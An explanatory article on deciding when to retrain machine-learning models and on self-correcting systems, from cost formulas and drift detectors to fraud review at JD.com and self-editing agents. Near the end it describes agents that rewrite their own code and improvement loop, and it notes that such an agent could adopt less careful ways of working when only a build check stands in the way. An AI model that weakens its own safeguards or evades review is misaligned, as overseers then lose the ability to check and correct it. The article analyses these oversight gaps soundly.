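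The choice of trigger hardly mattered once the deployed model also made a small update after every labelled example. On the artificial data, accuracy was between 77.1 and 77.4 per cent under every trigger, and never retraining did just as well. Dasari tested this only with a simple linear model whose labels arrived immediately, so it may not carry over to large neural networks. Constant updating also makes supervision harder, because a model that changes with every example, such as a fraud model that updates after each payment, never has a finished version for somebody to test and approve.

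### What a detector leaves out

Detectors of this kind test whether the error distribution has, in Dasari's words, "provably changed." The shop's owner needs to know whether retraining is worth the money, which depends only partly on whether the errors have changed.

Some shifts in data don't harm a model. In a set of 590,000 card transactions, Dasari found that 190 of 428 features had shifted between the first half and the second, yet the fraud model's performance didn't consistently fall. On the same data, the drift detector ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms before the drift occurred in 51 of 54 trial settings. Dasari attributes the false alarms to the volatile error rate that results when so few transactions are fraudulent, in this case 3.5 per cent.

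Other changes make a model less accurate, but only on predictions that nobody requests. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of an estate agency whose customers use its house-price model only for mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, a detector that monitors the whole market will signal a need for retraining, although the customers would hardly notice any improvement.

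A detector also takes no account of the cost of retraining, so it fires at the same moments whether retraining costs one euro or ten thousand. An engineer can make it less sensitive when retraining is expensive, but *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows in advance which sensitivity suits which cost.

### Pricing errors and retraining together

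Regol and colleagues start from the costs instead. They divide time into periods and look for the schedule of retrainings that minimises

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the deployed model's error over all periods).

The parameter α is the cost of one retraining relative to the cost of errors. If a retraining costs c, a wrong prediction costs e, and the model makes N predictions per period, then α = c/(eN). Suppose the shop's model checks 1,000 payments a month, a wrong prediction costs 2 euros on average, and a retraining costs 300 euros. Then α = 300/2,000 = 0.15, so one retraining costs as much as the extra errors from a 15-percentage-point rise in the error rate over one month.

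Suppose the model's monthly error over five months without retraining is 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.26, and that retraining resets the error to 0.10, after which it rises at the same rate.

| Retrainings | Error in each month | Total cost | With α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One, before month 3 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 | 0.66 + α | 0.81 |
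| Two, before months 3 and 5 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.10, 0.14, 0.10 | 0.58 + 2α | 0.88 |

One retraining reduces error by 0.24, so it is worthwhile if α is under 0.24. A second reduces error by only 0.08 more, so it is worthwhile if α is under 0.08. If α is 0.15, the shop should retrain once.

The system should also retrain at the right time. A threshold trigger set at 0.20 would fire after month 4, when the error had reached 0.22, and the new model would serve only in month 5. That saves 0.16 instead of 0.24, which is barely enough to justify retraining at α = 0.15. The decision also depends on the horizon. If the shop plans to replace the whole payment system after month 3, retraining before that month saves just 0.08 and isn't worth it, but a detector would raise the same alarm with or without that plan.

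Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L).

T is the number of periods, and L is the largest difference in error, on the same data, between two models trained one period apart. A new model lowers the error by at most L for each period it is newer than the old one, and the improvement lasts only for the remaining periods. If the largest possible total reduction in error is less than α, an extra retraining isn't worthwhile.

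The limit is mainly useful for checking whether retraining is worth considering at all. If the right-hand side is below 1, the best schedule has no retrainings, and the owner doesn't need triggers or forecasts. In the shop's example, T is 5 and L is 0.04, so this happens once α passes 0.64. The true break-even point is 0.24, so between those values the limit still allows retraining that isn't worthwhile. It was similarly loose in a test on artificial data, where it ruled out retraining only above α = 0.96, although the ideal schedule stopped retraining at about 0.5. In that test, Regol and colleagues had to estimate L from the largest difference they observed. An owner who does the same has a useful rule of thumb but no guarantee, because a later change could be bigger than any so far.

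### Forecasting the error of a model that doesn't exist yet

The shop example assumes that all future errors are known. A real system has to estimate them, and methods differ in what they base the estimates on.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis built the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm, or CARA, around what users ask. For a query q, such as a request for the price of a particular mansion, the cost of keeping the old model is

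ψ(q) = average over the new labelled data of [ similarity(q, x) × loss of the old model on x ].

CARA gives heavy weight to mistakes on houses that resemble the customer's mansion and almost none to mistakes on studio apartments. It adds up the weighted mistakes over all current queries, then subtracts the result of the same calculation on the model's training data. Without the subtraction, the system would retrain whenever customers started asking harder questions, even if the market hadn't changed and a new model would do no better.

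One version of CARA retrains when the estimate for the current batch passes a threshold. Another retrains when the sum of the estimates since the last retraining passes a threshold, and a third retrains at fixed intervals. For each version, the system finds the best threshold or interval by replaying past data with the given cost of retraining. In the third version, a higher cost leads to a longer interval.

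On a record of electricity prices in New South Wales, CARA's threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average, about as often as the ideal schedule, while ADWIN retrained 20 times and another detector, DDM, 11.6 times. CARA's average accuracy was lower, at 68 per cent, compared with 72 for ADWIN and 73 for DDM. It was below ADWIN's on all three real datasets, although Mahadevan and Mathioudakis conclude that CARA achieves better accuracy than the detectors with fewer retrainings. On the flight-delay data, the threshold version also retrained slightly more often than ADWIN. The results better support the claim that CARA's total cost was lower, but that cost includes the same similarity-weighted estimate that CARA tries to minimise.

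Regol and colleagues forecast the errors directly. Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), starts with a small table of how well the model from each past period did on data from later periods. With seven past periods, the table has 21 entries. A simple linear regression then predicts the error of any model, including one not yet trained, in any future period. It uses four inputs: when the model was trained, when it will be used, the gap between the two, and how much the data have recently shifted.

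The predictions are uncertain because there is so little data, so UPF treats each future error as a range of possible values with probabilities attached. It calculates the distribution of the total cost for retraining now and for keeping the old model, taking later retrainings into account. Then it compares the 95th percentiles, the costs that each choice has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Suppose keeping the model has a median cost of 0.90 and a 95th percentile of 1.30, while retraining has a median of 0.95 and a 95th percentile of 1.10. UPF retrains because the 95th percentile is lower, even though the median cost is slightly higher. In the next period it adds the newly observed error to the table and fits the regression again.

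This caution helped on five of the six datasets, where comparing 95th percentiles gave a lower cost than comparing medians. The exception was the electricity data.

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two artificial datasets, over eight periods each, and combined the costs at ten values of α. UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven, while CARA was slightly ahead on the airplanes dataset, which covers flight delays. UPF's lead varied widely. It closed about half of the gap between the next-best method and the ideal schedule on the electricity dataset, and slightly more than half on photographs from wildlife cameras, though the latter result comes from only three trials. On a set of restaurant and hotel reviews, UPF's cost was 0.1293 and CARA's was 0.1294, a difference too small to matter in practice.

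The electricity results show how the methods respond to price.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Cost at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% level) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA (threshold version) | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Ideal schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained once on average at either price, which was too seldom at the low price and too often at the high one. UPF retrained more often when the price was low, but still less than half as often as it should have, and its accuracy there was 75 per cent against a possible 83. UPF's small lead over CARA at the high price probably means nothing, because CARA made the ideal choice there, which was never to retrain, so CARA's slightly higher cost can't come from its decisions. Regol and colleagues ran CARA without the subtraction step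 described above, so the comparison isn't quite with the original method.

The forecast depends on the model's errors following some pattern over time. On a set of game reviews where the errors were less regular, UPF retrained roughly the right number of times when the penalty for retraining was low, but at the wrong moments, and it did worse than methods that retrained more often.

### From a better model to a better system

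An error rate is a poor measure of what a business loses. *Self-Adaptation for Machine Learning Based Systems* (Casimiro, Romano et al., 2021) gives the example of a fraud detection system, which may cost a business millions of dollars if it can't adapt its model to new fraud patterns or changes in transaction volume. The paper treats retraining as one of several possible repairs and fits the choice between them into the MAPE-K loop.

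The fraud-detection system in *Towards a Framework for Adapting Machine Learning Components* (2022) decides whether to retrain by estimating first how much retraining would improve the model, and then how much the better predictions would improve the utility of the whole system.

The shop example shows why the split is useful. Suppose the shop's model misses 20 per cent of fraud by value. A simple estimate of the improvement from retraining is the current error multiplied by the amount of new data and by a factor estimated from past retrainings. With three weeks of new data and a factor of 0.1, the predicted gain is 20 × 3 × 0.1 = 6 percentage points. The better model would save 600 euros in an ordinary week with 10,000 euros of attempted fraud, 2,400 in the week before Christmas with 40,000, and 180 in a quiet week with 3,000. If retraining costs 400 euros and the new model will serve for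 only a week before the next decision, the shop should retrain in the first two cases but not in the last, although the gain in accuracy is the same in all three.

If the shop sends every payment above 50 euros to a human reviewer anyway, improving the model's accuracy on those payments may save nothing, but the error rate would still include the full improvement.

Probabilistic model checking, which computes the choices that best serve a goal, then selects the strategy. It can account for the cost of retraining and the delay before the new model is ready, and it can compare retraining now with waiting for more data. In tests on real, public fraud data, the strategies came significantly closer to the optimum than periodic retraining or reactive retraining, which waits for a problem to appear.

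That result supports predicting the benefit of retraining before doing it, but it comes from one kind of system and one dataset. Reactive retraining may also have been a weak baseline, given the false alarms that ADWIN raised on the fraud data Dasari examined. And the method requires a good estimate of the gain. The simple formula above would predict twice the gain from twice the data, but real improvements level off, so a shop that has waited a long time would overestimate the gain.

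### When the labels arrive late

All these methods use labels to measure how well the model is performing, and in fraud detection labels can take weeks to arrive. A shop learns that it accepted a stolen card only when the cardholder complains, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. So a new scam can run for a month before the measured error rate rises. A system that retrains on a fixed schedule will still retrain on time, but on old labels.

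In Dasari's experiments, each label arrives immediately after the prediction, and Dasari expects reactive triggers to do even worse when labels are delayed. CARA needs labelled data in every batch, and UPF needs the errors from earlier periods. The fraud-detection work also assumed at first that the model's quality was known immediately. Later work on the same framework uses an estimate instead, and still finds its strategies closer to the optimum than periodic or reactive retraining. The predicted gain from retraining then depends on a prediction of how bad the current model is.

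Sadeghian and colleagues tested their system, RAR (Retrain-Alert-Rollback), with each label arriving 800 predictions late. RAR retrains only if a detector has fired, at least 70 per cent of the labels in the training window are available, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has fired but either of the other conditions fails, RAR keeps the old model and alerts a person. After retraining, it sends 20 per cent of the traffic to the new model until 300 labelled results are in, then all of the traffic for another 600 results. If the new model does clearly worse than the old one, RAR rolls back to the old model.

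One full retraining cycle takes about 6,390 predictions from the start of the drift. The system waits for training labels for roughly 2,700 of these and tests the new model for the other 3,700. On the electricity data, the detector found a new change about every 1,700 predictions, so the system was always adapting to conditions that had already changed.

This seems to have affected the results. RAR could finish a cycle between changes on three data streams, and on two of them it beat a policy that retrains whenever the detector fires. On the four streams where it couldn't finish, it did worse than that policy on three and matched it on one. Seven streams are too few to prove the connection, but in any system where conditions change faster than labels arrive and tests finish, retraining that waits for both will always finish after conditions have changed again.

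Waiting for evidence reduced unnecessary retraining. On a stream with one artificial abrupt change, RAR retrained twice before the change, while the detector-driven policy retrained 17 times. Yet on four of the five streams with changes introduced at known times, RAR ended with a worse balance of correct predictions against penalties than the detector-driven policy. The comparison penalized each retraining only as much as one wrong prediction, so unnecessary retraining had little effect on the result.

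### A price that someone has to set

That comparison would come out differently if retraining counted for more or fewer wrong answers, and no algorithm can find the right number in the data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis leave it to the administrator. If training takes five seconds and she counts it as equal to 150 wrong answers, she has decided that a second of computing is worth 30 mistakes, though few administrators could say whether it should be 30 or 3.

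A rough estimate of α may be good enough. In the five-month example, any α between 0.08 and 0.24 leads to the same schedule. Regol and colleagues gave UPF and CARA wrong values of α on the game reviews and found that only large errors raised the cost by more than 1 per cent. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. The same is true for the shop. If the true α is 0.10 and the owner believes it is 0.30, she never retrains and pays 0.90 instead of 0.76, which is 18 per cent too much. In the reverse case, she retrains once and pays 0.96 instead of 0.90, which is 7 per cent too much.

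A hundredfold error in weighing retraining against wrong predictions matters more, and it is plausible. Sadeghian and colleagues planned their comparison with one retraining counted as 0.1 to 5 wrong predictions. On streams of up to a million predictions, that adds almost nothing to the total, and the two policies that retrained most did best. RAR beat both of them and the policy of never retraining only when each retraining counted for much more, and only on some streams. On a dataset about forest types, it did so when one retraining counted as about 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. Above that range, never retraining was better.

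They also tested a simple rule. When the detector fires, the system multiplies the measured fall in accuracy by the number of predictions it expects to make before the next change, and retrains if the result exceeds a threshold, the number of mistakes retraining must prevent to be worthwhile. With a fall of 5 percentage points and 10,000 predictions to come, retraining could prevent 500 mistakes. At low thresholds, this rule beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams. At a threshold of 1,000 mistakes, it almost stopped retraining on the forest data, and accuracy fell to 42.5 per cent. Even with a correct threshold, the rule can fail in this way if the forecast is bad. Here, the system had estimated the time to the next change from the gaps between earlier alarms, and the estimate was too short.

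A missed fraud costs the shop money, while a false alarm turns away an honest customer, perhaps the same one every week. The experiments by Regol and by Sadeghian weight both errors equally. Engineers could weight them differently, but then somebody has to decide how many honest customers the shop may turn away to stop one fraud.

### What it costs to check a new model

A system deciding whether to retrain a model should account for the computing bill, which is easy to look up, and for the time and risk of checking that the new model is safe to use, which are the hardest part to estimate. A test on live traffic takes time, and if the new model is bad, it harms some customers during the test.

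Sadeghian and colleagues measured this drawback by adding their two-stage test to the policy that retrains whenever the detector fires. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, the test made the overall result worse on 11 of 13 streams. It rejected many new models that would have been improvements, with up to 57 rollbacks in a single run. It reduced the largest drop in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams.

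The test did no better on the kind of fault it was meant for. On one stream, the researchers changed the units of some values and deleted others, subtly enough to get past the automatic data checks. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back at least one poor model after the fault began. Even so, over about 540,000 predictions, its score was about 26,000 correct predictions lower than that of the policy that deployed every new model untested, after subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. Much of that gap came from other parts of RAR, which trained its new models on fewer examples.

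These experiments don't justify skipping the test. Their score is a total in which every mistake counts the same, but people test new models mainly to catch the rare one that does serious damage, such as a fraud model that blocks every customer from one country. A score that counts a thousand such refusals the same as a thousand scattered mistakes will undervalue the test. How much depends on how likely such a model is and how much harm it would do, neither of which the experiments measure.

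Regol and colleagues count experts' time and the risk of deployment as part of the cost of retraining, and they expect α to be high where the stakes call for extensive validation. Suppose a day of expert review brings the shop's α to 0.30, while automatic tests alone would bring it to 0.07. With the review, the lowest-cost schedule is never to retrain, and the shop keeps an ageing model that is wrong 26 per cent of the time by month 5. With only the automatic tests, the lowest-cost schedule retrains twice, the total cost falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and no person looks at either new model. The formula counts the review only as a cost, because the total leaves out the harm that review might prevent unless someone estimates that harm and includes it.

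## Systems that correct their own decision-making

The managing system relies on models of its own, and they go out of date just as a fraud model does. Suppose the online shop adds videos to its pages, so that each server can handle 45 requests a second instead of 60. When traffic reaches 400 requests a second, the planner still uses the old figure of 60 and rents seven servers, which can handle only 315. Customers wait, the monitor reports a missed goal, and the planner repeats the calculation and gets seven again.

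A second layer can break this cycle. This layer is a control loop that monitors the managing system instead of the shop, using its predictions, its decisions and their outcomes. Here it would detect that seven servers handled less traffic than predicted and replace the 60 with 45, after which the planner would choose nine servers. Other designs retrain a predictor, redraw the categories the planner uses, or rewrite its instructions, as the reviewing model does in the POLARIS system of Pandey and colleagues. A person may have to approve the change, an automatic test may block it, or it may take effect unchecked. A bad correction to the planner can do more harm than a single bad reconfiguration because it affects every later decision until somebody notices.

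### Recognising a new kind of situation

*Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) adds a second layer to managing systems that use machine learning. This layer stores the managing system's inputs, the state of its learning model and the actions it took. At intervals, it compares the newest inputs with those from every earlier situation and records a new situation if none match. It then retrains the learning model on data from the current situation and prompts a person to check doubtful labels.

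The first test used the DeltaIoT sensor network, with 1,500 simulated cycles representing ten days. The simulation included intermittent interference of the kind that building machinery might cause. Without the second layer, the median share of lost messages rose from 6.2 to 19.6 per cent during the interference. The share was about 11.5 per cent with the layer, compared with 8.8 per cent for a system with perfect predictions. The layer identified 18 situations without human help. Retraining on all past data after every cycle worked about as well, but each retraining took longer than the last. After 6,500 cycles, or about six weeks, a retraining would no longer have finished before the next decision was due.

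In the second test, software had to identify a gas from the readings of 16 ageing sensors before sending it to users. Confirming the type of gas takes a chemical test, so labels are expensive. For each new situation, the layer asked an operator to check only the five readings out of 20 about which the classifier was least certain. Accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for a classifier retrained on the previous batch and 0.35 for one that never changed. The operator's answers came from a dataset with known labels, so they were never wrong.

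### When somebody has to rank the options

The two researchers then studied changes in the adaptation options themselves in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024). They used a larger version of DeltaIoT with 1,296 options, each plotted on a chart by its predicted message loss and energy use. Before the system starts, its owners mark and rank regions of the chart, and the system picks an option from the highest-ranked region it can reach. If interference then changes what the options can achieve, many points move to parts of the chart that nobody has ranked.

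Every ten cycles, or 100 minutes, the second layer counts the points outside all known regions. If they make up at least a fifth of all points, it groups them into new regions and shows these to an operator. The operator can redraw a boundary, for instance to separate options that use little energy from those that use a lot, and then gives each new region a place in the ranking.

The table shows the main scenario after the new regions appeared. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 in which message loss counts for 80 per cent and energy use for 20.

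| System | Lost messages | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier, computed offline | 17.65% | 0.81 |
| Second layer with the operator's ranking | 17.96% | 0.80 |
| Second layer without a ranking | 38.04% | 0.58 |
| Learned filter, no second layer | 37.32% | 0.59 |

Across all scenarios tested, average utility was 0.79 with the ranking and 0.68 without it. The gain came mainly from three of the six orders in which the new regions could appear. In the other three, every system did well.

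Gheibi and Weyns conclude that operator feedback is "essential". In this design that is true almost by definition, because the system can't use a region that has no rank, and without the operator it behaves exactly as if it had no second layer. No person took part in the experiment. The simulator ranked the new regions by a fixed rule, such as less message loss first and less energy use second, and did so without delay or mistakes. So the experiment shows that the system needs somebody's preferences, and that a rule written in advance could supply them. A person is needed when the rule no longer fits, for example if every new option loses so many messages that the owners would rather collect fewer readings.

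### Checking decisions against a simulator

An operator's ranking shows what the owners want, but many of a managing system's errors are about facts, and a good simulator can find some of those without a person. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated hospital robot that escorts patients and helps a doctor fetch equipment. The mission must succeed with a probability above 0.9, and the managing system can change settings such as the robot's speed or its distance from people. Detailed simulation is too slow for decisions during a mission, so the planner uses a fast predictor trained on 500 examples.

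Suppose the predictor gives a higher speed a 0.93 chance of success, and the robot speeds up. In the background, the second layer runs the same configuration through the simulator, which gives only 0.84 because the battery is low. The two figures fall on opposite sides of 0.9, so the layer treats the decision as a failure. It then fits a simple linear model to the predictor's outputs around that configuration to find which inputs affected the prediction most. If speed mattered a lot and the limits on human fatigue hardly mattered, it generates 50 new configurations that vary widely in speed and only slightly in those limits. The simulator labels them, and the layer retrains the predictor on the old and new examples. If the mission is still under way, the robot can use the retrained predictor immediately.

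Benecchi and colleagues ran 100 adaptation requests, repaired the predictor after failures, and ran the same requests again. The share of successful adaptations rose by an average of 10.88 percentage points when a statistical model checker served as the trusted reference, and by 6.89 points when the reference was a second learned predictor trained on twice as much data. Most of the gain came from adding data near the failure. With the model checker, nearby examples chosen at random raised the share by 10 points, and those guided by the explanation raised it by 11.33. But the explanation took only about a second, while the model checker took an average of 16 seconds for each configuration, or about 14 minutes for all 50.

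Because the second run repeated the requests that had led to the repairs, the gains may be smaller in situations that are new to the predictor. The check also comes too late to prevent the first mistake, since the robot is already moving faster. The layer checks only configurations that the planner chose, so if the predictor wrongly rejects a good option, the planner never picks it and the simulator never corrects the error. The DeltaIoT filter of Quin and colleagues guards against this by also verifying a few randomly selected rejected options.

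### Finding the cause before choosing the remedy

Adding more data does not solve the problem if the data are faulty, as they were when the shop's checkout page began recording cents instead of euros. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a broken sensor that makes 80 per cent of the labels in one batch meaningless.

One approach diagnoses the cause of a drift alarm before choosing a remedy. After a drift detector fires, the system assigns probabilities to possible causes, for example 0.95 to faulty data, 0.03 to concept drift and 0.02 to a model that fits its training data too closely. It proposes remedies for the likely causes, tests them on recent data, and adopts the best one only if it performs better than the unchanged model. In the implemented version, a language model makes the diagnosis from a statistical summary of the data before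 and after the change. In one case it flagged a negative insulin value, which is impossible, and attributed the problem to data entry.

If ζ(z) is the probability given to cause z, the system chooses remedy a with probability

π(a | ζ) = Σ ζ(z) × π(a | z), summed over all causes z.

The expected loss is therefore a weighted average of the losses from acting on each cause. An average can't be lower than its smallest value, so the best diagnosis puts all the weight on one cause. For this reason, Rauba and colleagues judge a diagnosis by its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. But entropy measures only certainty, so a diagnosis that is completely sure of the wrong cause gets the same perfect score as one that is completely sure of the right cause. The test at the end has to catch the mistake.

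In a simulated diabetes task, the researchers changed how the disease depended on the patients' data and also corrupted 5 per cent of the values in two columns. Accuracy was 0.93 with diagnosis, about 0.70 with three standard ways of updating the model, and 0.44 with no update. With eight corrupted columns, accuracy with diagnosis fell to 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the best of the other methods. The comparison favours diagnosis, because the researchers planted a fault that cleaning the data could fix, and none of the other methods could clean data. It doesn't show how often a language model would identify a fault that nobody had planted. The final test also needs recent, correctly labelled data, which the system may lack when a sensor breaks.

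### Fraud investigation at JD.com

JD.com, one of the world's largest online retailers, uses a self-correcting system daily to investigate suspicious orders. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu et al., 2026) describes the system, in which a language model proposes a verdict of benign or malicious, with reasons, for fraud experts to review. The model draws on a knowledge base of 1,850 entries that experts helped to build. In one example, nine accounts order coffee through the same internet address, and the model's first analysis points to automated fraud. The model then retrieves an entry about how people in an office building often share a connection, finds that the delivery address is an office tower, and changes the verdict to benign.

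JD.com sent 80 per cent of live requests to Sherlock and 20 per cent to its older system of rules and conventional models. The average review took 3.13 minutes with Sherlock and 15.24 without it. Experts accepted 82 per cent of Sherlock's verdicts, compared with 31 per cent of the older system's. Cases handled per day rose from 945 to 4,600, but this is the same gain as the shorter review time, since both figures changed by a factor of 4.9.

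Acceptance is different from accuracy, however. On 1,000 cases that experts had labelled, a version of Sherlock built on JD.com's own small model caught 84 per cent of the fraud, compared with 82 per cent for the older system. But it also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the honest cases, compared with 4 per cent for the older system.

Fraudsters change their methods, so JD.com updates Sherlock in two ways. When a new trick appears, staff can add an entry to the knowledge base, which takes effect almost immediately. The slower way is to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. When a verdict or its reasoning is wrong, experts write a brief correction during their normal reviews. Software expands each correction into a chain of reasoning that raises a suspicion, rules it out or confirms it, and ends at the expert's conclusion. The model is trained on these chains, then trained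 to favor the expert's conclusion over its own first attempt.

Fine-tuning starts when the share of verdicts that experts accepted over the last seven days is falling and has dropped 5 per cent below its stable level after the previous update, for example from 82 per cent to about 78. During a 90-day evaluation, changes in fraud tactics reduced this rate twice, and it recovered both times. It settled at 86 per cent after the first cycle and reached 87 after the second. Lu and colleagues put the rise in the system's ceiling at about 3.5 per cent.

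The update can be called autonomous, since software prepares the examples and starts the fine-tuning, but experts supply the judgment behind it. Their rejections of the system's verdicts trigger the fine-tuning, and their corrections provide the training data. If they stopped reviewing, the system would have no sign that fraud had changed and nothing new to learn from.

It is also hard to tell how much of the recovery came from fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues treat the gradual rise over the seven days after an update as evidence that the update worked, but a seven-day average would rise gradually even if the model had improved overnight. The evaluation had no comparison group that kept the old model, so new entries in the knowledge base or another change in tactics could explain part of the recovery.

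### When the standard itself is wrong

These loops correct decisions against some standard, and none of them can correct the standard.

| Loop | What signals a mistake | What changes | What can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong self-adaptation with new options | Options outside every ranked region | The regions and their ranking | The operator, by not ranking a region |
| Verify, Augment, Improve | The simulator contradicts the predictor | The predictor | No check in the design |
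| Self-healing machine learning | A drift detector fires | The data or the model | An automatic test against doing nothing |
| Sherlock | Experts reject more verdicts | The language model | Experts, one verdict at a time after the update |

Benecchi and colleagues assume that their simulator is right, and their method does not address differences between the simulator and the hospital. If the simulator left out the trolleys in the corridors, the second layer would "correct" a predictor that had been rightly cautious about speed, and the robot would drive faster. The reported success rate would not reveal the error, because the researchers measured success against the same reference that had guided the repairs. A hospital would have to compare the simulator with the results of real missions, and could synchronise the two continuously, as Benecchi and colleagues suggest.

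A loop can also train on its own outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models a classifier that gains new examples in every round, some labelled by people and the rest by its own latest version, and retrains on all its data. Accuracy improves with the extra data, but bias also increases, by an amount that depends on the share of new examples people label. Suppose 20 per cent of payments are fraudulent, and the model always flags 2 percentage points more than the share labelled as fraud in its training data. If people label half of the new examples, the model will eventually flag 24 per cent of payments. If they label only a tenth, it will eventually flag 40 per cent, with the same 2-point error in each round. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) lists studies of such amplification in fields from computer vision to clinical trials.

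The problem can still arise at JD.com, where experts review the verdicts, because they see the model's verdict and reasons before they decide. If an expert accepts a verdict without really checking it, the label comes from the model even though a person approved it.

Suppose the model is right in 80 per cent of cases, and experts accept every correct verdict and catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones. They will accept 82 per cent of verdicts. Then a new kind of fraud reduces the model's accuracy to 72 per cent. If the experts still catch 90 per cent of errors, acceptance drops to about 75 per cent and fine-tuning starts. If they have come to trust the model and now catch only 60 per cent, acceptance rises to 83 per cent and fine-tuning doesn't start, even though more than one in eight of the accepted verdicts is wrong. These figures are illustrative, as Lu and colleagues did not measure how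 often experts accept errors. A rising acceptance rate can therefore mean that the model has improved or that its reviewers have become less critical.

JD.com could tell the two apart by giving experts a random sample of cases without the model's verdict. A 2 per cent sample would be 92 cases a day. If each took the old 15 minutes instead of three, total review time would rise by about 8 per cent.

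Some systems can check their decisions against an independent standard that nobody has to approve. Hadadian Nejad Yousefi, Degeler and Lazovik (2024), in *Self-Adaptive Service Selection for Machine Learning Continuous Delivery*, built a loop that switches between models for forecasting hourly energy demand. The actual demand becomes known regardless of what the model predicted. The system also runs other models in parallel on samples of the data, so it can detect when one of them would have done better than the model in use. On 16 years of data, it reduced errors by up to 34 per cent compared with the best single model, close to the 38 per cent that a perfect choice of model would have achieved. Fraud investigators have no such measurement, because a fraud that everyone missed may never be discovered.

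### Loops that rewrite themselves

In all these designs, engineers fix the second layer in advance. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit for AI agents. An agent's behaviour depends on its language model and on the code around it, which chooses the tools, instructions and parts of its history that the model sees. An Exo agent can edit this code while it works, using the same tools it uses for its tasks. For example, if most of a diagnostic report is irrelevant, the agent can write a tool that filters the report. It can also change the code that determines when and how it looks for improvements.

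A faulty edit could disable the agent and the code it would need to repair itself, or erase the record of what it had tried. Exo therefore keeps the execution history, the earlier versions and the mechanism that activates new code out of the agent's reach. Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo's agent with the same agent without the ability to edit itself, and found that self-editing improved efficiency while correctness stayed about the same. On new tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, model costs fell by 61 per cent, or 43 per cent including the cost of learning, with the same 96.9 per cent pass rate. On 20 new service failures, the median time to a diagnosis fell by 35 per cent.

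*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that gains are harder to trace when a system can change its method of improvement. If an agent does better after rewriting both its tools and its way of choosing them, either change may be responsible. Changing the method also doesn't help in every setting. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) tries to separate the causes of a gain by giving each of three levels of improvement its own agent and timetable. It adopts a change to the code around the model only after measuring a gain on the full set of tasks used for adaptation. After such a change, it doesn't retrain the model on data collected before it, because those data came from the earlier system.

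Exo has no such requirement by default. Its activation mechanism checks only that the new code builds, so an agent could adopt a way of working that uses fewer resources but is less careful.

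## Automating the path from specification to operation

Exo's agents edit the code around their own models. Companies also use agents to edit the software their customers use. When the online shop needs more capacity, the planner picks from 22 known options, but it can't pick a bug fix from a list because the code for the fix doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to decide what the fix should do, write it, test it, deploy it and monitor the results. Agents can now do some of the work at each step.

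### From an alert to a proposed repair

LaunchDarkly sells tools for switching software features on and off while a program is running. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor*, a September 2026 post by the engineer Ari Salem, describes how one team handed much of its alert response to three agents. The alerts come from a monitoring service and from the tool that releases new versions. Someone used to read each alert, open the logs, decide whether the problem was real, work out the cause, and fix it or pass it on. There were many alerts, and each one interrupted other work.

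A triage agent now reads the logs, the monitor's definition and the state of recent releases, and posts a summary. If it has medium or high confidence that the alert is a real incident requiring action, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program. A validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and hand the case to a person. An implementation agent takes the approved plan, changes the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it takes effect. It links the pull request to the ticket, looks up the on-call engineer and asks them for a review.

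Salem writes that the loop runs "without routine human intervention", which is true up to the pull request. People still review the code and handle cases where the agents' confidence is low. The validator checks only alerts that led to a plan, so if the triage agent dismisses a real fault as noise, the only trace is a summary in a chat thread. A team could guard against this by having the validator check a small random sample of dismissed alerts, as the DeltaIoT filter does with rejected options.

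The team first used reactions to messages in the chat program Slack to signal the next agent to start, but according to Salem those signals were unreliable. A ticket's status is more durable, so an agent can try again after a failure and an engineer can see later how far a case got.

Agents can also make requests. LaunchDarkly lets agents that use its tools report a missing function, a bug or a confusing error message, and each report starts a chain of automations that investigate it and work toward a fix.

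### One repair at the online shop

Suppose the shop's owner installs a similar loop and lets it continue past the pull request. It first has to handle the update that made the checkout page record amounts in cents instead of euros. The fraud model therefore reads a 20-euro order as 2,000 euros and blocks an honest customer. The table shows how the repair proceeds.

| Step | What the agent decides | What it passes on | Where a person remains |
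|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The rise in blocked payments is real and began with the update | Log extracts and a likely cause | Takes the case if the agent is unsure |
| Specification | Amounts must be in whole currency units when they reach the fraud model | A description of the change and of the tests it must pass | Can correct the description |
| Code | Divide every amount by 100 | The changed files | Usually absent |
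| Tests | Try orders of 5, 20 and 300 euros | The results, all passes | Usually absent |
| Review | The change matches the specification | Comments on the pull request | Approves or refuses |
| Deployment | Give 5 per cent of customers the new version, then everyone | A record of the version in use | Authorises it, sometimes in advance |
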